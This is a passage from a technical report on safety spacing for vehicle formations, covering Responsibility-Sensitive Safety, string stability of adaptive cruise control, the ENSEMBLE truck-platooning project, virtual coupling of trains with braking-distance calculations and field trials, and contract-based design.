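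A situation is "dangerous" when the distance is below $d_{\min}$. From the moment it becomes dangerous, the rear vehicle may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must remain stopped.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions proceeds step by step in time. A vehicle that starts at a safe distance can't collide without first entering a dangerous situation. When that situation begins, the distance is exactly enough for the prescribed response, so the vehicle either regains a safe distance or stops in time. The same argument then applies again. If every vehicle in a lane behaves like this, none hits the one ahead, however long the line is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and extend it to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians.

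The proof is useful for platoons because it works pair by pair, so engineers don't have to analyse each formation separately and the rule still applies when a vehicle leaves. In the three-truck example, RSS with $b_{\max}$ set to at least 7 m/s² would have kept the rear truck at least 20 metres behind the lead truck, rather than 15, after the middle truck left.

The pairwise proof depends on giving the duty only to the rear vehicle. If the front vehicle also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a vehicle in the middle of the line could be required to brake and accelerate at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the proof would then fail.

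The conclusion rests on several premises:

- every vehicle follows the rule, and starts from a safe distance;
- no vehicle brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ or rolls backwards;
- every vehicle can really brake at $b_{\min}$ and respond within $\rho$;
- each vehicle knows the distance and both speeds;
- its hardware and software work as designed.

The second and third are most at risk in a platoon because trucks' brakes vary so much. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the rear vehicle can't know how hard the front one can brake. A high value for $b_{\max}$ is rarely wrong but leads to overly cautious driving, and an infinite value would mean treating every vehicle ahead as stationary. They want regulators to choose the values. With $b_{\min}$ at 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ at 8 m/s², an automatic truck at 80 km/h has to stay about 21 metres back even if it responds in 0.1 seconds. Shorter gaps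 require replacing the general values with facts about the particular trucks.

A front truck that hits something is harder to deal with, because it may stop within a few metres, far more sharply than by braking. If every vehicle complies, the front truck won't hit another vehicle from behind, but it could still hit a fallen load or a rock. To stop safely in that case, the follower in the first example would need a gap of about 52 metres, its full stopping distance. Railways have traditionally spaced trains by the same rule, called absolute braking distance. Running a platoon with shorter gaps means accepting the risk of a collision, and the safety case must include an estimate of how likely such a sudden stop is.

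Another objection, from *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS states equations of motion but doesn't express its obligations and permissions in formal logic, so nobody can derive what follows from them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this by formalising RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proving that vehicles following the rule within a lane don't collide. The method also carries the proof over to program code. The step from premises to conclusion is then very secure, but a theorem prover can't establish the physical premises, such as that a truck's brakes deliver 5 m/s².

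IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must at least consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions or require a particular formula. A developer can use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to meet the standard, but a vehicle that meets the standard doesn't necessarily keep the RSS following distance.

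### When small disturbances grow

Suppose the leader of a platoon lets its speed rise and fall gently in a regular rhythm. The second vehicle's speed will soon rise and fall in the same rhythm, by a larger or smaller amount. The ratio between the two amounts is the gain at that frequency. Engineers calculate it from the transfer function $\Gamma$, which describes how the follower's controller turns the speed variation ahead into its own. A platoon of identical vehicles is string stable if the peak gain is no more than one:

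$$\max_{\omega}\,|\Gamma(j\omega)| \le 1,$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency of the disturbance.

A gain slightly above one does little harm with one follower but a lot in a long platoon. With a gain of 1.1, a 2 m/s drop in the leader's speed grows to $2 \times 1.1^{10} = 5.2$ m/s at the tenth follower. In a platoon travelling at 80 km/h, the 26th follower would have to stop, although the leader slowed by only 7 km/h.

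The gain depends on the disturbance's frequency, so a platoon may damp fast disturbances and amplify slow ones. *NOVA* (2026) derives simple driving rules from recordings of human drivers. One of these rules amplifies disturbances with periods longer than about 39 seconds and damps faster ones. A short test in which the lead vehicle taps its brakes could miss this amplification.

To see why the following distance matters, consider a common model of adaptive cruise control (ACC), the system in many cars that keeps a set distance using radar or a camera. It sets the car's acceleration to

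$$\dot v = k_1\,(s-\eta-hv) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}}-v),$$

where $s$ is the gap, $\eta$ the gap at standstill and $h$ the time headway, meaning the number of seconds by which the car aims to follow. The number $k_1$ expresses how strongly the car corrects its gap, and $k_2$ how strongly it matches the speed ahead. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability, which for this model comes to

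$$k_1h^2 + 2k_2h \ge 2.$$

If the car tries to keep a fixed distance at every speed, the headway $h$ is zero and the condition can never hold. A longer headway always helps. For the simplest controllers, which react to the gap but not to the speed of the car ahead, Korbmacher and colleagues state that the headway must be at least twice the time the car takes to adjust its speed. Sensor delays make disturbances more likely to grow.

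Radio allows shorter headways because a follower can learn that the vehicle ahead is about to slow down before its speed changes. Disturbances can still grow if the headway is too short. In a simulation in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026), they grew along the line at a headway of 0.2 seconds but not above 0.4 seconds, which is about 9 metres at 80 km/h.

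### Cruise control on the road

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. Each test car used its ACC to follow a lead car through set speed patterns, first at the shortest following setting and then at the longest. Satellite receivers recorded both cars. The manufacturers keep their control software secret, so the researchers fitted the model above, with a sensor delay added, to each car's recorded behaviour. All seven car models were string unstable at both settings.

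The cars fell well short of the condition. With the fitted values, its left side is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the minimum is 2. This calculation leaves out the sensor delay. The car that responded most strongly to the speed of the car ahead had a headway of 0.8 seconds on its shortest setting. To meet the condition with the same responses, it would have needed about 2.5 seconds.

Gunter and colleagues then tested the result on a line of cars. Seven identical cars followed a lead vehicle at 50 mph with ACC at its shortest following setting, and the lead vehicle quickly slowed to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front of it. By the last car, the 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. The last car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC worked, so the system switched off and left the driver in control. The fitted model had predicted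 that the last car would stay above 33 mph, so models of this kind may underestimate how much disturbances grow.

The study covered only two makers, checked only one model in a long line, and didn't compare the cars with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances. But later measurements suggest that the result wasn't peculiar to those cars. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2020 test of five ACC cars from four makers at the AstaZero track in Sweden, which showed clear instability and response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. A ten-car test in Hungary, which led to Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues' *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (2021), confirmed the instability. In a Dutch-led trial, seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk a collision.

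Studies disagree somewhat about whether longer headways restore stability. Data from several European tests suggest that a long setting can, while Gunter and colleagues found that in most models it only slowed the growth of disturbances. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the system slow to respond. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, warn that some current cars may fail even the simpler test of whether a line of them settles down behind a leader driving steadily.

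Some evidence suggests that automatic following can be stable. In a 2018 experiment described by Korbmacher and colleagues, 21 cars on a circular track fell into stop-and-go waves, which largely disappeared when one car switched on a controller with a long headway. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) argues that ACC can be stable without radio if it tracks several vehicles ahead. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) considers four radio-linked vehicles, with each follower using data from the two ahead, and finds that values measured on its test vehicle satisfy the stability conditions. But its trial began from standstill with the leader pulling away, which is much easier to handle than hard braking at motorway speed.

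### Why a platoon needs both properties

String stability doesn't prevent collisions. Suppose trucks drive 8 metres apart at 80 km/h, and their controllers shrink every small disturbance by a tenth. The platoon runs smoothly on an ordinary journey, but then the front truck makes an emergency stop at 6 m/s². The second truck fully applies its brakes 0.1 seconds later and slows at only 5 m/s². It needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the front truck at a relative speed of about 15 km/h. The transfer function doesn't show this risk because it describes a controller with no limit on braking.

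Collision avoidance doesn't prevent disturbances from growing either. The cars in the eight-vehicle test didn't collide, but a 6 mph drop in speed grew to 25 mph along the line. Trucks that keep the RSS distance and have a gain of 1.1 would behave the same way. Some of the danger then falls on people outside the platoon, because a driver behind the last truck suddenly meets a vehicle braking hard for no visible reason.

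Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter condition that makes disturbances die away without overshoot and also guarantees collision avoidance. The guarantee holds for ordinary following, but not for a truck whose brakes have reached their limit. A safety case should therefore treat the damping of disturbances and collision avoidance as separate claims, with separate evidence. Designers have begun to treat them separately, as in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026).

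### What ENSEMBLE built and what it left to the driver

ENSEMBLE's partners, including Europe's main truck makers, first planned for trucks to follow 0.8 seconds apart (18 metres at 80 km/h), with a driver responsible in each cab. The preliminary safety analysis gave this arrangement integrity level D, the highest for road vehicles. A driver can't take over in 0.8 seconds, so the automatic system would have had to meet requirements that the partners thought unachievable in the short term. They replaced the plan with two others.

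| | Support function | Autonomous function |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | One in every truck, each responsible for driving | One in the lead truck only |
| Steering | The driver | Automatic in the following trucks |
| Time gap | About 1.5 s | As little as 0.3 s |
| Status | Tested with seven brands | Specified on paper |

The support function controls speed and distance. Drivers still steer, choose a safe following distance and check that the system is following the right truck. The function may brake at up to 3.5 m/s². If that is not enough, it warns the driver, who must brake harder unless the truck's separate emergency braking system activates.

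Several requirements protect the vehicles behind. The system must be string stable and must not brake more than necessary to keep its gap. When a truck opens its gap on purpose, it may decelerate at no more than 0.5 m/s², because otherwise several trucks opening gaps at once could force the last one to brake sharply.

Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022), in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, examined 43 combinations of malfunction and driving situation for the support function. Only two needed an integrity level, one A and the other B. In both, the last truck brakes at 3.5 m/s² for no reason while a car follows closely behind. The case with the longer gap received level B because cars follow at that distance more often. For the demonstration, the remedy was a warning sign on the back of the trucks and an escort vehicle to keep other traffic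 at a distance.

This favourable result depends heavily on assumptions the partners chose for a demonstration lasting about three hours. The drivers were trained experts who could respond to a fault within 1.8 seconds, and there were no steep hills or extreme weather. The analysis also assumed that every truck's emergency braking system would always intervene if the platooning system failed to brake. Without that intervention, even an expert taking 1.8 seconds to respond, in a truck with equally good brakes, would hit the truck ahead. At 80 km/h a truck covers 40 metres in that time, and the minimum gap of 1.4 seconds is only 31 metres. The analysis supports the demonstration well, but a haulier with ordinary drivers would need a new analysis.

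It also left out mechanical failures, which ISO 26262 doesn't cover. Mascalchi and colleagues acknowledge that a cracked brake disc in a loaded truck following at a short distance could cause an accident of the worst severity, and recommend sensors to detect such cracks early.

Pezzano and colleagues examined 208 cases for the autonomous function and arrived at 16 safety goals, ten of them at level D. Radio, steering, braking and propulsion would all have to meet that level, in some cases with a backup. Each truck would also have to estimate its own braking ability and set its gap accordingly, but nobody yet knew how to make that estimate reliably.

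The partners held nine test sessions between March 2020 and September 2021. Because of the pandemic, all seven brands were together only at the last one, in Spain. There the partners discovered that they had interpreted the radio specification differently. Some trucks updated their position in the platoon as soon as a new encryption key arrived, while others waited until they had switched to it. A temporary fix allowed the final demonstration on a public road to go ahead. In a separate stress test with eight trucks, radio communication began to degrade. Both problems appeared only when trucks from different makers drove together, so tests of a single brand would be poor evidence for a mixed platoon.

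### Truck platooning in 2026

According to ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022), only the autonomous function offered fleet owners a direct business case, mainly because it would save on driver costs. The support function was more likely to benefit society, through safer traffic and better use of the road. At least 15% of trucks already drove at or below the support function's following distance, without any link between them.

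Since then, single trucks have started to reduce the need for drivers without platooning. In September 2026, two electric trucks without cabs, built by the Swedish company Einride, began carrying freight daily between warehouses in Marysville, Ohio, partly on public roads. Remote operators watch the trucks and can intervene (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026)). The trucks belong to the same Ohio and Indiana programme as the two-truck platoon on Interstate 70, which still has a driver in each cab. Volvo and the software company Waabi have started commercial runs between Dallas and Houston, so far with an observer in the driver's seat (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026)).

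A platoon with one human driver at the front now competes with driverless trucks, which can leave when they are loaded and don't have to find partners on the same route. That removes most of the commercial reason for the autonomous function as ENSEMBLE conceived it. Driverless trucks could still form platoons to save fuel and road space, and they would respond faster than any human driver. But they would have the same brakes as other trucks, so following at 0.3 seconds would still require knowing that each truck can stop as sharply as the one in front.

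## Virtually coupled trains and the distance between them

Steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so a train needs far more room to stop than a truck does. Railways therefore keep trains at least an absolute braking distance apart, a rule road traffic never had. Virtual coupling drops this rule to allow shorter gaps, so requirements on how the trains behave toward one another have to provide the protection instead.

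### From blocks to braking distances

Most railways divide the track into sections called blocks and allow only one train into each at a time. The drawback is that a train that has just entered a block closes all of it to the train behind, as Mullankuzhy, Parise and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtually Coupled Train Set conceptual studies (VCTS)*, a study for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership.

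Moving block has no fixed sections. Each train calculates its own position, checks that no carriages have detached, and reports to a control centre by radio. The centre then permits the following train to run up to a point just behind the reported tail. Engineers call this the "brick wall" principle, because the follower treats the train ahead as a wall. Without fixed sections, the gap can shrink to the absolute braking distance. Some metros already work this way, and main lines have pilot installations.

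In virtual coupling, the trains also send one another their position, speed and acceleration. The follower then assumes that the train ahead also needs some distance to stop, which shortens the gap to the relative braking distance.

The formula for road platoons gives both the absolute and the relative braking distance. In one example, two trains travel at 160 km/h. The follower takes 2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 0.63 m/s², while the leader brakes at 0.70 m/s². The follower covers 89 metres before it starts to brake and 1,568 metres while braking, so its absolute braking distance is 1,657 metres. The leader stops in 1,411 metres, so the relative braking distance is the difference, 246 metres.

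As with trucks, the brakes account for more of this gap (157 metres) than the delay does (89 metres). Limiting the leader's braking to 0.63 m/s² would remove the 157 metres, but the leader would then travel 157 metres further before stopping for a rock or a broken rail.

### If the train ahead stops short

If the leader derails and comes to rest within 200 metres instead of 1,411, a follower that started 1,657 metres back stops well before the wreck. One that started 246 metres back hits it at about 141 km/h, even if it learns of the derailment at once and brakes after the usual 2 seconds.

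The same calculation for other gaps gives a less obvious result.

| Gap at 160 km/h | Speed difference at first contact |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 25 km/h |
| 15 m | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 76 km/h |
| 246 m | 141 km/h |
| 1,000 m | 86 km/h |
| 1,657 m | No contact |

When the gap is only a few metres, the trains collide before their speeds differ much. At 246 metres, the leader has already stopped when the follower arrives, and the follower has lost little speed. The most dangerous gap is about 185 metres, so at this speed relative braking distance puts the follower close to the worst position if the leader stops short.

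### Whether to give up the absolute rule

Mullankuzhy and colleagues note that parts of Europe's rail network are close to capacity and that new lines are expensive. They consider the brick-wall principle inefficient because it leaves out the speed and brakes of the train ahead, information that the following train could have.

Mechanically coupled trains support their case. When an operator joins two trains into one, the rear half follows the front with no gap, and nobody demands a braking distance between them. If the front half derails, the rear half is in the accident too. Someone who accepts that risk might reasonably ask why trains coupled by radio should have to meet a stricter standard.

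The table gives part of the answer. A mechanical coupler keeps both halves at the same speed, so the rear half cannot run into the front half at 141 km/h. The coupling usually joins the brakes as well. On trains with a continuous air brake, a broken coupling lets the air out and stops both halves automatically. A broken radio link stops neither train unless the designers have made the follower brake when it receives no signal. The comparison with mechanical coupling therefore works best for virtually coupled trains that run a few metres apart with nearly equal brakes, and poorly for trains a few hundred metres apart.

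The absolute rule has never given complete protection either. A derailed train may block the neighbouring track just as another approaches from the opposite direction, and no spacing rule prevents that collision. Railways evidently tolerate some risk from sudden obstacles. But trains on neighbouring tracks pass each other in seconds, whereas a virtually coupled train is at risk for as long as it follows its leader.

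Relative braking distance may still be defensible, but as with platoons, the safety case then needs an estimate of how often a leader will stop short. For trains, the severity of the collision also depends heavily on the gap.

### Hazards within the formation

A virtually coupled formation has hazards that a single train lacks, besides the risk that the leader stops short. Several of these arise when trains separate, join or exchange data.

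**Points** are the movable rails that send a train one way or the other at a junction. If both trains take the same route, the points must stay locked until the last train has passed. If the routes differ, the points have to move between the trains, and until they have locked, the second train must still be able to stop short of them. If moving and locking takes 10 seconds, a follower at 160 km/h covers 444 metres in that time and still needs its full braking distance of 1,657 metres, so it has to be about 2,100 metres from the points when the leader clears them. The trains therefore have to separate to more than the absolute braking distance before such a junction, which cancels the benefit of coupling there.

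To join the train ahead, the follower has to go faster than the leader, which lengthens the gap it needs. Mullankuzhy and colleagues simulated a coupling manoeuvre at 140 km/h with a speed difference of 30 km/h. With the follower at 140 km/h and the leader at 110 km/h, the braking rates used above require a gap of 611 metres, compared with 198 metres when both trains run at 140 km/h. The follower therefore has to slow down as it closes in, and for several minutes it runs at gaps where a sudden stop by the leader would be very serious.

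**Measurement errors.** Баранов, Бестемьянов and colleagues (2022) derive a spacing rule that allows for these in *Методика выбора длины виртуальной сцепки по требованиям безопасности*, a conference paper on how to choose a safe gap. They compare the follower's ordinary service braking with the leader's harder emergency braking. In simplified notation, the gap is

$$L=\frac{(v_F+\Delta v_F)^2}{2b_F}-\frac{(v_L-\Delta v_L-b_L nT)^2}{2b_L}+E,$$

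where $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the measured speeds of follower and leader, $\Delta v_F$ and $\Delta v_L$ the largest possible errors in them, and $b_F$ and $b_L$ the two braking rates. $T$ is the time one message takes, and $n$ the number of message periods by which the follower's information may be out of date. $E$ adds up the errors in the two positions and in the leader's length. The rule assumes the worst throughout: the follower is faster than it measures, and the leader is slower and has been braking hard since its last message.

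Speed errors increase the gap far more than position errors do. For the two trains at 160 km/h, a position error of 80 centimetres adds 80 centimetres to the gap, while an error of 1 m/s in each train's speed adds 134 metres.

**Lost messages.** Баранов and colleagues report that sending 24 bytes over the 160 MHz railway radio takes 0.14 seconds. They choose $n$, the number of consecutive failed messages to allow for, so that a longer run is acceptably rare. If one message in ten fails and the failures are independent, the chance of nine in a row is one in a billion. Adding two periods for the age of the data gives a delay of 1.5 seconds, which adds 68 metres to the distance between the trains.

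The assumption that messages fail independently is weak, because in a tunnel or near a jammer, one failed message makes the next failure much more likely. A gap of 246 metres is safe only if the follower receives prompt warning that its leader is braking, so the follower can't wait for a lost link to come back. It has to start braking, which means an unreliable link would stop trains often.

The rule also leaves out the time the follower's brakes take to build up, and at 160 km/h each second of that delay adds 44 metres. It does not cover a leader that stops faster than its emergency brakes could stop it.

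### Fault trees for moving block and virtual coupling

*Towards a Fault Tree Analysis of Moving Block and Virtual Coupling* (Aoun, Goverde and colleagues, 2022) compares how the two systems can fail. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and two universities in Naples, started from an unsafe train movement and worked back to its possible causes. They first built the tree for moving block, drawing on existing analyses of the European Train Control System (ETCS), and then added the faults that virtual coupling introduces.

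Most of these come from the radio link between trains. The leader's message may not reach the follower, or the follower may receive a wrong message from the train directly ahead. The on-board computer's job is also harder because it has to monitor two limits at once, the moving point behind the leader and the ordinary limit that applies if the trains separate, on purpose or by accident.

The tree omits driver error on the assumption that automatic train protection, which brakes a train that exceeds its limits, would always intervene. That is reasonable for moving block, but virtual coupling changes those limits, so the safety case would need new evidence that the protection still works.

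ETCS specifications allow one dangerous failure in a billion hours for the equipment on a train, and the same for the trackside equipment. A third of each allowance is for sending and receiving messages. In the more detailed fault tree that Aoun and colleagues published in 2024, nearly every junction is an "or", meaning that any one of the faults below it can cause the fault above. Failure rates add up at such junctions, so a new radio link uses up part of a fixed allowance. Aoun and colleagues concluded that either the allowance has to be divided differently or the radio equipment has to be better.

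These allowances cover equipment failures, so they do not limit the risk from a leading train that derails. Suppose, for illustration, that a leading train stops abruptly once in 10 million hours. A follower at relative braking distance would then crash about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for its own equipment. More reliable electronics would hardly reduce the crash rate.

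### How much closer, and at what cost

Aoun, Goverde and colleagues (2024) quantified the comparison in the later study, *Analysis of safe and effective next-generation rail signalling systems*. They simulated four trains on a 24-kilometre stretch, with speeds, lengths and brakes typical of five kinds of railway, to find the shortest headway (the time between one train and the next) that avoided unplanned braking. They then lengthened the delay in the trains' position reports until the trains had to brake.

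| Railway | Headway, moving block | Headway, virtual coupling | Longest tolerable report delay, moving block | Longest tolerable report delay, virtual coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed | 53 s | 12 s | 3.9 s | 1.2 s |
| Main line | 43 s | 12 s | 3.8 s | 1.5 s |
| Regional | 40 s | 13 s | 3.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Urban | 39 s | 17 s | 2.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Freight | 69 s | 34 s | 3.9 s | 0.8 s |

The headways for virtual coupling apply only between trains in the same formation. Successive formations keep the moving-block headway, so a line full of two-train formations gains much less than one would expect from the table. At the main-line figures, running trains in pairs would reduce the average headway from 86 seconds to 55.

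Virtually coupled trains can also tolerate less delay in the information they receive. In the model, a position report takes at least 0.5 seconds, so a virtually coupled freight train can tolerate only 0.3 seconds of further delay.

The researchers then varied how often position reports fail. On the high-speed line, virtual coupling caused as little braking as moving block only when its failure rate was about a third as high. This is a modest demand, because in both systems unplanned braking appeared only at failure rates above one in 10 million, roughly 180 times the highest rate allowed in the researchers' fault tree.

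The study measures safety by how many times a train has to use its service brakes, with no collisions or derailments in the model. Frequent braking is a warning sign, but trains in a formation that rarely brakes may still be too close together to stop safely in an emergency.

To allow for emergencies, the study uses a "dynamic safety margin", which Quaglietta and colleagues introduced in 2022. This extra distance depends on speed, rail grip, radio and control delays, and position error. Its largest part allows the follower to stop with gentler service braking even if the leader uses full emergency braking.

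The published figures do not seem to leave every follower enough room to stop with only its service brakes when the leader makes an emergency stop. In the model, emergency braking is one and a half times as strong as service braking. On the high-speed line, a 12-second headway at 83 m/s leaves 668 metres between the trains. By the stopping formula, a follower using its service brakes at 1.0 m/s² needs 1,148 metres behind a leader braking at 1.5 m/s², before allowing for any delay. The gaps for main-line and freight trains are also too short, by 48 and 45 metres, but those for regional and urban trains are long enough. In the three cases where the gap is too short, the follower would have to make an emergency stop too. That could still prevent a collision, but it is less protection than the margin is meant to provide.

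The model has no junctions, which Aoun and colleagues leave to later work. Coupled trains must separate wherever their routes diverge, so the gain on a real network will depend heavily on how often that happens.

### Europe's design and its radio trials

Mullankuzhy and colleagues describe virtual coupling as technology at an early stage. Their design divides decisions among four layers.

- The service layer passes on the demand for journeys.
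- The strategic layer decides which trains couple, in what order, where and when.
- The tactical layer sets target speeds and gaps for the whole formation.
- The operational layer, on board each train, controls traction and brakes.

The division helps a safety case because it shows which layer should prevent each hazard. For example, the strategic layer has to split a formation before a station whose platform is too short for both trains. If that layer decides wrongly, the drivers or automatic controls would receive the decision as a normal instruction, and each train could carry it out perfectly.

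The deliverable's claim that trains can couple and uncouple on the move "without risk" because they don't touch is too optimistic. Avoiding contact removes the dangers of mechanical couplers, but the hazards at junctions and during joining exist only because the trains move separately.

Its security analysis treats the link between trains as a target for attack. Project partners met in Gothenburg in 2024 to list threats, such as someone impersonating a train, altering its messages or blocking them. They rated the severity and likelihood of each threat and used the ratings to set target security levels for the zones of the system. The method follows IEC 62443, a standard for the security of industrial control systems. The ratings describe risk before any protection is added, so they help designers decide where protection is needed but can't show that a finished system is secure.

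The spacing rule determines how much harm a false message can do. If an attacker falsely reports that the leader is braking, the follower slows down unnecessarily. If the attacker reports a steady speed while the leader is braking, a follower at relative braking distance may hit the leader. At absolute braking distance, a false report of the leader's speed is harmless because the follower's safety doesn't depend on that speed. A false position can be dangerous under either rule.

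DLR tested the radio link between trains in low-speed trials in the Netherlands, reported in *Test planning execution and analysis of Short Range Communications and Relative Localisation* (Unterhuber and Mullankuzhy, 2026). The team mounted ultra-wideband radios, which send very short pulses, on two passenger trains in a yard at Amersfoort. The radios exchanged data and measured the distance between the trains by timing how long the signals took to travel. The yard's overhead lines, parallel tracks and parked trains reflect signals, which makes the task harder. Satellite receivers and a laser tracker supplied the true positions.

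The link lost few messages at up to 250 metres, and directional antennas worked better than ones that transmit in all directions. The measured distance was off by 20 to 80 centimetres. That is very good for a gap of 15 metres or more, but Unterhuber and Mullankuzhy state elsewhere in the same document that coupled trains must hold their gap to within centimetres.

Range may be a tighter limit than accuracy. At 160 km/h, the relative braking distance in the worked example is 246 metres before any safety margin, almost exactly the longest distance tested. A follower approaching from 1,657 metres would need another link for most of the way. Mullankuzhy and colleagues consider the planned 5G railway radio network, FRMCS, necessary for virtual coupling.

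The trains also moved slowly, so the trials support a claim about communication and measurement but do not show whether a formation is stable or safe as a whole, as Unterhuber and Mullankuzhy acknowledge.

### Virtual coupling in daily service

Russia already uses virtual coupling every day. The number of virtually coupled pairs of trains on its eastern lines rose from 614 in 2020 to 35,863 in 2023, according to the developers' submission for a state prize, which the science ministry, Минобрнауки, published. The Krasnoyarsk Railway's total for the first ten months of 2026 was four times its total for the same period of 2024, but only 5% higher than in 2025. The railway has trained 1,200 drivers and assistants for virtual coupling, Богданов reported.

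The Russian system solves a different problem from the one European researchers are working on. Rozenberg, Ozerov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparison of Train Traffic Parameters for Various Virtual Coupling Use Cases* that the leader sends the follower its speed and the signal shown in its cab. A driver normally has to slow down at a yellow signal because the next one may be red. With data from the leader, the follower's automatic driving system can judge whether the next signal will clear in time. Tikhonov (2024), who advises the head of the company that makes the system, writes in *Deploying virtual coupling* that trains can now pass a yellow at the highest speed possible.

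According to the prize submission, the shortest possible interval between trains is 8 to 10 minutes and depends on the existing automatic block signalling. The average interval in 2022 was 9.6 minutes. The system brings trains closer to the minimum but does not change it.

None of the figures for these services indicates a gap shorter than absolute braking distance. The shortest spacing that Rozenberg and colleagues consider is three blocks, or 3 kilometres. A train travelling at 80 km/h can stop in that distance by braking at only 0.08 m/s², a fifth of the freight service braking rate in the Delft and Naples study. Tikhonov quotes the head of Russian Railways as saying that five virtually coupled trains ran about 4 kilometres apart in a test.

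The margin could become thin at yellow signals. If a block is 1 kilometre long, a train that passes a yellow at 80 km/h has to brake at 0.25 m/s² to stop before a red. A freight train that can brake at 0.4 m/s² on level track can do that. On a descent of 1 in 50, gravity cuts its braking to about 0.2 m/s², and the train would run roughly 200 metres past the red signal unless the system had slowed it beforehand. A safety case would need to show that the automatic driving system accounts for the slope, the load and the brakes every time it decides to maintain speed.

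Russian Railways tested the system on diesel locomotives in 2026 between Tynda and Berkakit, on the Baikal–Amur line. The trains weighed from 1,600 to 6,300 tonnes, and the trials included using the locomotive and wagon brakes together. ПРАЙМ reported that the company planned to equip five of these locomotives by the end of the year and begin introducing the system more widely in 2027. The announcement described the interval between trains only as the minimum possible. On a line with ordinary block signals, that minimum would again be several minutes.

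According to *На БАМе начинают тестировать беспилотное движение поездов* (ДВ-РОСС, 2026), the regional government expects trains on the line to run almost nose to tail in future, with cameras and AI monitoring the track for obstacles. Cameras on the leading locomotive could make some sudden stops less likely by detecting obstacles early, but they would do little about a broken axle or a rail that gives way under the train.

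We can tell whether the seven coal trains in China's December 2025 trial ran closer together than absolute braking distance only if we know their gap, speed and brakes. The weight of the formation isn't enough.

Of these trials, only the one at Amersfoort clearly used gaps that could be shorter than absolute braking distance. A regional train that brakes at 0.6 m/s² after a 2-second delay needs about 54 metres to stop from 25 km/h and about 12 metres from 10 km/h. The Dutch trains ran 15 metres apart, which would have been less than absolute braking distance at their top speed of 25 km/h but more at their lowest speed of 10 km/h. A collision at 25 km/h in a closed yard is also far less dangerous than one at 141 km/h with passengers on board. The evidence on relative braking distance at line speed therefore still comes from calculation and simulation.

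## Contracts between members

The gaps calculated for trucks and trains all depend on facts about another vehicle, such as how hard it can brake and how soon it reports that it is braking. When different companies build the vehicles, contracts record which of these facts each company must guarantee and which it relies on the others to guarantee.

The idea of contracts comes from software. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014) wrote *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* with supply chains in mind, where a manufacturer subcontracts the design of subsystems that must work together on arrival. Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2022) point out in *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems* that contracts also help after a change, because engineers can re-verify the changed part alone.

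### How contracts combine

The formal definitions below follow *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026). Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all conceivable behaviours of the group, where one behaviour is a complete record of what every member does over time. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of subsets of $\mathcal{B}$, where $A$ contains the behaviours that meet the assumption and $G$ contains those that meet the guarantee. A member satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours in $A$ is also in $G$. The contract does not restrict behaviours outside $A$, so by convention $G$ includes all of them.

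A contract $(A', G')$ refines $(A, G)$ if

$$A' \supseteq A \quad\text{and}\quad G' \subseteq G,$$

which means that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Any member that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original.

The composition of two contracts $(A_1, G_1)$ and $(A_2, G_2)$ is the contract with

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2)\,\cup\,\big(\mathcal{B}\setminus G\big).$$

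When two members' contracts are composed, the resulting contract guarantees everything that either member guarantees. It requires both members' assumptions to hold, except where their guarantees already rule out a violation. If the composed contract refines the contract for the whole group, then members that satisfy their own contracts together satisfy the group's. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) sets out this result, which can be applied without examining the members' internals.

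### A leader and a follower

The two trucks from the following-distance example could have these contracts.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | The road is dry, and nothing solid blocks its path. | The road is dry. The leader never slows faster than 6 m/s². News of its braking arrives within 0.05 seconds. |
| Guarantees | It never slows faster than 6 m/s². It sends a message within 0.02 seconds of starting to brake. | It matches the leader's speed, up to 80 km/h, at least 11 metres behind. Within 0.05 seconds of a braking message it brakes at 5 m/s² or harder until it stops. |

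The follower starts braking at most 0.1 seconds after the leader. It needs a gap of just under 10.5 metres by the formula for road platoons, and it has 11, so the trucks do not touch.

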